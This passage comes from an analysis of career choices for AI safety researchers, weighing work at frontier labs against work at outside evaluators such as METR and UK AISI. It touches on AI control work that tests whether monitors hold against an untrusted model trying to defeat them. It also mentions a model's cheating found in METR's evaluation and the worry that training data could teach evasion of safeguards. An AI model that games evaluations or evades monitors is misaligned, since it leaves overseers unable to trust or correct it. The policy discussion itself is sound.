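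Some people work at a lab early in their careers and then stay outside the labs. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and has also been a research fellow at Georgetown University and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making charity. Hedley now heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman uses the example to argue that labs, funders and evaluators draw on the same small group of people. A job-seeker's reputation at one employer, good or bad, will therefore probably reach the others.

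Private evaluators seem to face few formal limits on moving. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that METR helped develop, has a checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. The METR evaluator in talks with Anthropic could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman objects that the question also misses recent jobs. Cunningham worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but its checklist didn't mention his recent job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

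Bak-Coleman illustrates the danger with an imaginary evaluator who is offered a job at four times their salary by the company they are assessing and decides to be generous in the assessment. METR's pay makes such a raise unlikely for its researchers, though stock could still tempt them. A UK civil servant is more exposed, since the lab in the four-year illustration pays $700,000 a year with stock at grant value, almost five times the UK AISI salary.

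The rules may tighten if regulators adopt the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Government staff already face restrictions. British civil servants may need approval before taking an outside job connected with their official work, and it can come with a waiting period. Former US officials can't represent a company to the government on specific matters they handled in office.

### Job security and the shortage of auditors

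METR depends on donors, but it isn't short of money now. If its 35 staff cost $400,000 each a year, salaries would total $14 million annually, and METR's roughly $71 million in recent commitments would cover them for about five years. Computing, office costs and new hires would use up the money sooner. According to 金融界, Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by a lack of suitable people. She would ideally like the team to be many times larger. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage was already limiting the questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally.

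Public funding carries different risks. A new government can cut or redirect an institute, and the American one lost two directors in 2026. British civil servants have some protection because they can join UK AISI on loan from another department and agree in advance on the grade they will return to. Outsiders who want similar security can check whether a post is permanent.

New audit laws could create many more jobs than donors have created. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills for the strongest proposals. A Massachusetts bill, for example, would require annual audits of developers' compliance and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people could answer both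 the technical questions and questions about a company's internal governance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not impossible.

These jobs are hard to get despite the shortage. METR wanted at least eight years of professional experience for its cloud infrastructure post, and its cyberforensics investigators must have handled severe security incidents from start to finish. Newcomers may do better at UK AISI, whose June engineering post started at Level 3, with a salary of £65,000 to £75,000. People with both technical skill and experience in audit or regulation should be especially well placed, given what Frazier describes.

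Much of the demand still depends on legislation. The Massachusetts bill was unfinished when Irwin wrote in November 2026, and a federal bill requiring audits was unlikely to pass in that Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer were drafting another bill, under which the government would do some of the auditing while private organisations grew, which could create public-sector jobs first. Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks clear regulation might also persuade more lab employees to join METR even though it offers no stock. Illinois has already passed its law, and someone who joined an evaluator in early 2027 would have about a year's experience when compulsory audits begin there.

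## Where can a safety researcher have more effect?

A researcher who wants to change how a lab trains and safeguards its models can probably do more inside that lab. Outside evaluators are better placed to show governments and the public how dangerous the models are. Nobody has measured what one more researcher achieves in either place, so this comparison relies on the arguments of people who have made the choice and a few cases in which outside work influenced a lab's decisions.

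### Evidence that companies do not control

Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, whatever its staff want, and that slowing down requires political will. Benton doubts the public will develop it "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. At METR, Benton hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

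Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that he had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their more capable successors, because nobody yet knows how to make models safe enough for it. He plans to study how misalignment arises during training, whether existing safeguards are adequate, and whether the industry is on track to solve the problem. He could have studied the first two at Google, at least for Google's models, but the third is much easier to study and write about frankly from outside the company.

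Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk of loss of control and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Evaluators are often discussed as inspectors who verify a company's claims, but she thinks this is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its overseers.

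Labs are part of the audience. Cotra says competing labs find it legally and socially hard to share details in private, so they learn about each other mainly from what they publish. Lab researchers have told her they read rivals' reports to see how others handle alignment training or monitoring, but the reports rarely have enough detail for them to copy the methods. She also wants independent scientists to help set safety standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than lab staff from faster progress.

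The public already hears many warnings about AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment-science lead, publicly agreed while still working there. These statements showed that some insiders were frightened but gave outsiders little to check, while METR's report on the Hugging Face incident gave them far more. Outside work is most valuable when a company would rather not publish the evidence, but that is also when redactions do the most damage, as they did in the November assessment of Anthropic.

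### Several labs and small teams

METR's staff can also affect several labs at once. No employee of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could have compared all four from the inside. But ideas from inside one lab can also spread to others. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want careers working on major global problems. The evaluators' advantage is that they can compare companies, but only while several companies give them access.

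A new researcher makes up a larger share of a small team, but that share is a poor guide to their effect because somebody still has to act on the team's findings. In August 2026, a new hire would have added about 3% to METR's staff, and another full-time researcher on the November assessment would have added 40% to that team. A lab researcher with hundreds of colleagues may still get one safeguard into a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

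80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that joining a lab makes no difference because someone else would take the job anyway. The person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and the labs' high salaries suggest a shortage of talent. The same reasoning applies to evaluators, perhaps more strongly, since METR says it can't find enough suitable people.

### What insiders can do

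In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, made one of the best recent cases for working inside a frontier lab. He called company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level".

Shah explains that building a model such as Gemini is hard because Google has to produce a single set of weights that follows instructions, runs quickly, works in many languages and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change made for safety can unexpectedly upset any of these, so a lab can make only a few such changes at a time, and someone has to show that each one won't break anything else. Shah's team already had plenty of ideas but needed people to get obvious improvements into the product, which meant more software engineering and less research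 than two years earlier.

An outsider can suggest such a change but can't make it. Shah advises outsiders to treat a lab as apathetic, even though its staff do care, and to spell out exactly what it should do and why doing so won't interfere with its other goals. Insiders can also see problems while a model is still in training, and they don't have to negotiate for access. 80,000 Hours adds that insiders may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators.

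Some important jobs exist only at labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out how it should behave. Cotra, who had spent years on the same research programme as Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, went to METR, a third-party evaluator, instead.

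Shah also doubts the value of much of the testing done before a model's release, because he thinks capabilities grow smoothly enough for a lab to predict roughly what its next model can do. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change sharply after small changes in training. By late 2026 METR was investigating incidents and working inside Anthropic, and his criticism applies less to that work. Shah would like the safety community to put more effort into expert oversight of the companies.

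Employees at frontier labs can influence their company's conduct as well as its models. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges them to use their expertise and influence soon, because they may lose both. It reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. It also cites Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of UK AISI, so following this advice can include moving to another organization.

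In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, against an AI deal with the Pentagon and trying to reach the chief executive directly. Google signed the deal anyway. A safety researcher with authority over a monitoring system may still have almost no say over a contract that senior management wants.

Shah and Benton disagree mainly about what stands in the way of safety. If the main obstacle is the difficulty of fitting known safeguards into a complicated product, another good engineer at a lab would help a great deal. If it is competition between labs, a lab that hires that engineer will still be under pressure to move too fast, and outside evidence that helps governments slow every lab could matter more. Both obstacles are real, and Shah was speaking before the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents made Benton's worry about competition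 more pressing, but they also gave the labs more safeguards to build.

In its guide, 80,000 Hours gives its overall recommendation on lab jobs as "it's complicated". It considers some safety, security and policy jobs at labs among the most useful anywhere, but warns against jobs that mainly speed up the development of more powerful AI, and warns that social pressure from colleagues can be enough to change a person's views. The guide's last substantial update was in August 2024, before embedded assessments gave outsiders some of the access it lists as an advantage of lab jobs.

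### Cases of outside influence

Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control as outside research that had been especially useful to Google DeepMind. AI control aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Redwood distinguished trusted models, which are too weak to be dangerous schemers, from stronger untrusted ones, and showed how to test whether safeguards would hold if the untrusted model tried to defeat them. Google had already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's work changed how Shah thought about testing the monitoring. He told Wiblin that Google would probably use arguments of this kind to show that Gemini is safe to use inside the company.

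Government testers have prompted quicker repairs. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent had access to. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had little reason to wait, since the flaws were specific and fixing them didn't require delaying a product or giving up a commercial goal.

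METR has had a broader influence through frontier safety policies, in which a lab says in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous for the lab's current safeguards, and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR helped develop the idea, but a lab had to adopt it before its rivals did. Anthropic published the first policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and California has since required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

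The promises inside these policies have lasted less well. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as The Next Web noted in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). Shah thinks firm commitments are a mistake because researchers change their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, many favoured adding alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could help with that research. Now many would rather filter it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. This is a good reason to let labs revise their methods, but a weaker reason to let them drop a promise to pause, since that promise matters most when pausing is expensive.

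METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not visibly change OpenAI's plans. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after METR published, despite the cheating METR had found. METR had not called for a delay, so OpenAI did not overrule it. CAISI's researchers had more influence over the release than METR's did if their findings contributed to the government's request for a limited first release, but the government has not disclosed enough to tell whether they did.

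### Access or talent?

How much one more recruit would help METR depends on what limits its work. In a 2024 forum comment, METR said it was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations to all the top labs at short notice. But it considered the labs' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck, especially for tasks that needed little staff time, such as giving feedback on a safety policy or placing an employee inside a lab to observe. By August 2026, Beth Barnes was saying that the main constraint was a lack of suitable people.

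If access is the bottleneck, a new researcher adds little, because METR can't send anyone to a lab that won't admit them. METR would gain more from a good negotiator, a law that requires access, or a lab employee who argues for letting evaluators in. If talent is the bottleneck, the same researcher could help METR do a good job on an investigation it would otherwise turn down or do badly.

In late 2026, outside evaluators are probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a lack of access, at least at the labs that cooperate. Anthropic has given METR access, and several other companies have agreed to hire auditors. In the Hugging Face investigation, another experienced person could have checked more of the evidence that the team left to AI agents.

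But no matter how many people METR hires, a lab can decline its requests for access or redact the best evidence, so an extra researcher may improve METR's private understanding more than the public's. Someone considering METR could ask which investigations it has recently been unable to do for lack of staff, and which because a lab refused.

### Does METR take people from other safety work?

A good recruit for METR may already be doing useful work elsewhere. In a forum dispute earlier in 2026, Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied with a list of 14 people, including Barnes, who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably have worked on related projects otherwise.

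Barnes went through the names. Several had come straight from university or had done only part-time or short-term research, and others had worked in grant-making or operations. She conceded that she had earlier overstated her claim, but still thought METR had not noticeably reduced the supply of technical safety researchers. For comparison, she named about 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked full-time in the field. Another participant agreed that METR's effect was small and called Anthropic's "massive".

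Barnes and the critic were partly counting different kinds of people. The critic thought that organisers, communicators and people who can start new projects were scarcer than technical researchers, and METR has hired several such people. Barnes counted technical staff because most of METR's jobs are technical. For technical staff alone, her argument was the stronger one at the time.

Barnes's description of her staff fits the hires of September 2026 less well. Benton came from Anthropic's safety team. Engels had been studying post-training and stress-testing alignment at Google DeepMind, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Both had the full-time technical experience that Barnes said few of her staff had, and METR hired them from labs rather than from another independent group. If Shah is right about the importance of company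 safety teams, their departure is a real loss. Google DeepMind lost a second safety researcher, Bilal Chughtai, in the same few weeks, and Shah had said in December 2025 that it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Do evaluators lend labs unearned credibility?

Some critics fear that evaluators make labs look safer than they are. A company can publicize an outside test, and many readers will assume the testers had full access and could have stopped the release. The worry is greater if, as Gyges argues, METR is not independent enough to be a meaningful check.

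In the 2024 forum discussion, METR said it had objected to the word "audit" because it did not want to "accidentally safety-wash" the labs. Outsiders had wrongly come to think that METR officially oversaw all the labs and would raise the alarm if it found something worrying. METR also said it did not want to discourage competing evaluators. If it ever had a formal arrangement with a lab but was too busy to run a test, it expected to say publicly that it was at fault.

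This is a good reply to the charge that METR misleads people, but METR can't control how others interpret its work. Someone who heard only that METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol would not know that OpenAI had the right to approve the post, or that METR distrusted its own measurements. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which is better evidence that METR's approval isn't automatic.

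Safety researchers inside a lab also lend it credibility. A respected team can reassure customers, regulators and recruits even when management ignores its advice, and its members are usually less free than METR to say publicly that they are being ignored. Benton describes former colleagues who felt trapped between leaving their work to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. An evaluator's staff face a milder version of this choice when a lab offers them useful access on terms they dislike.
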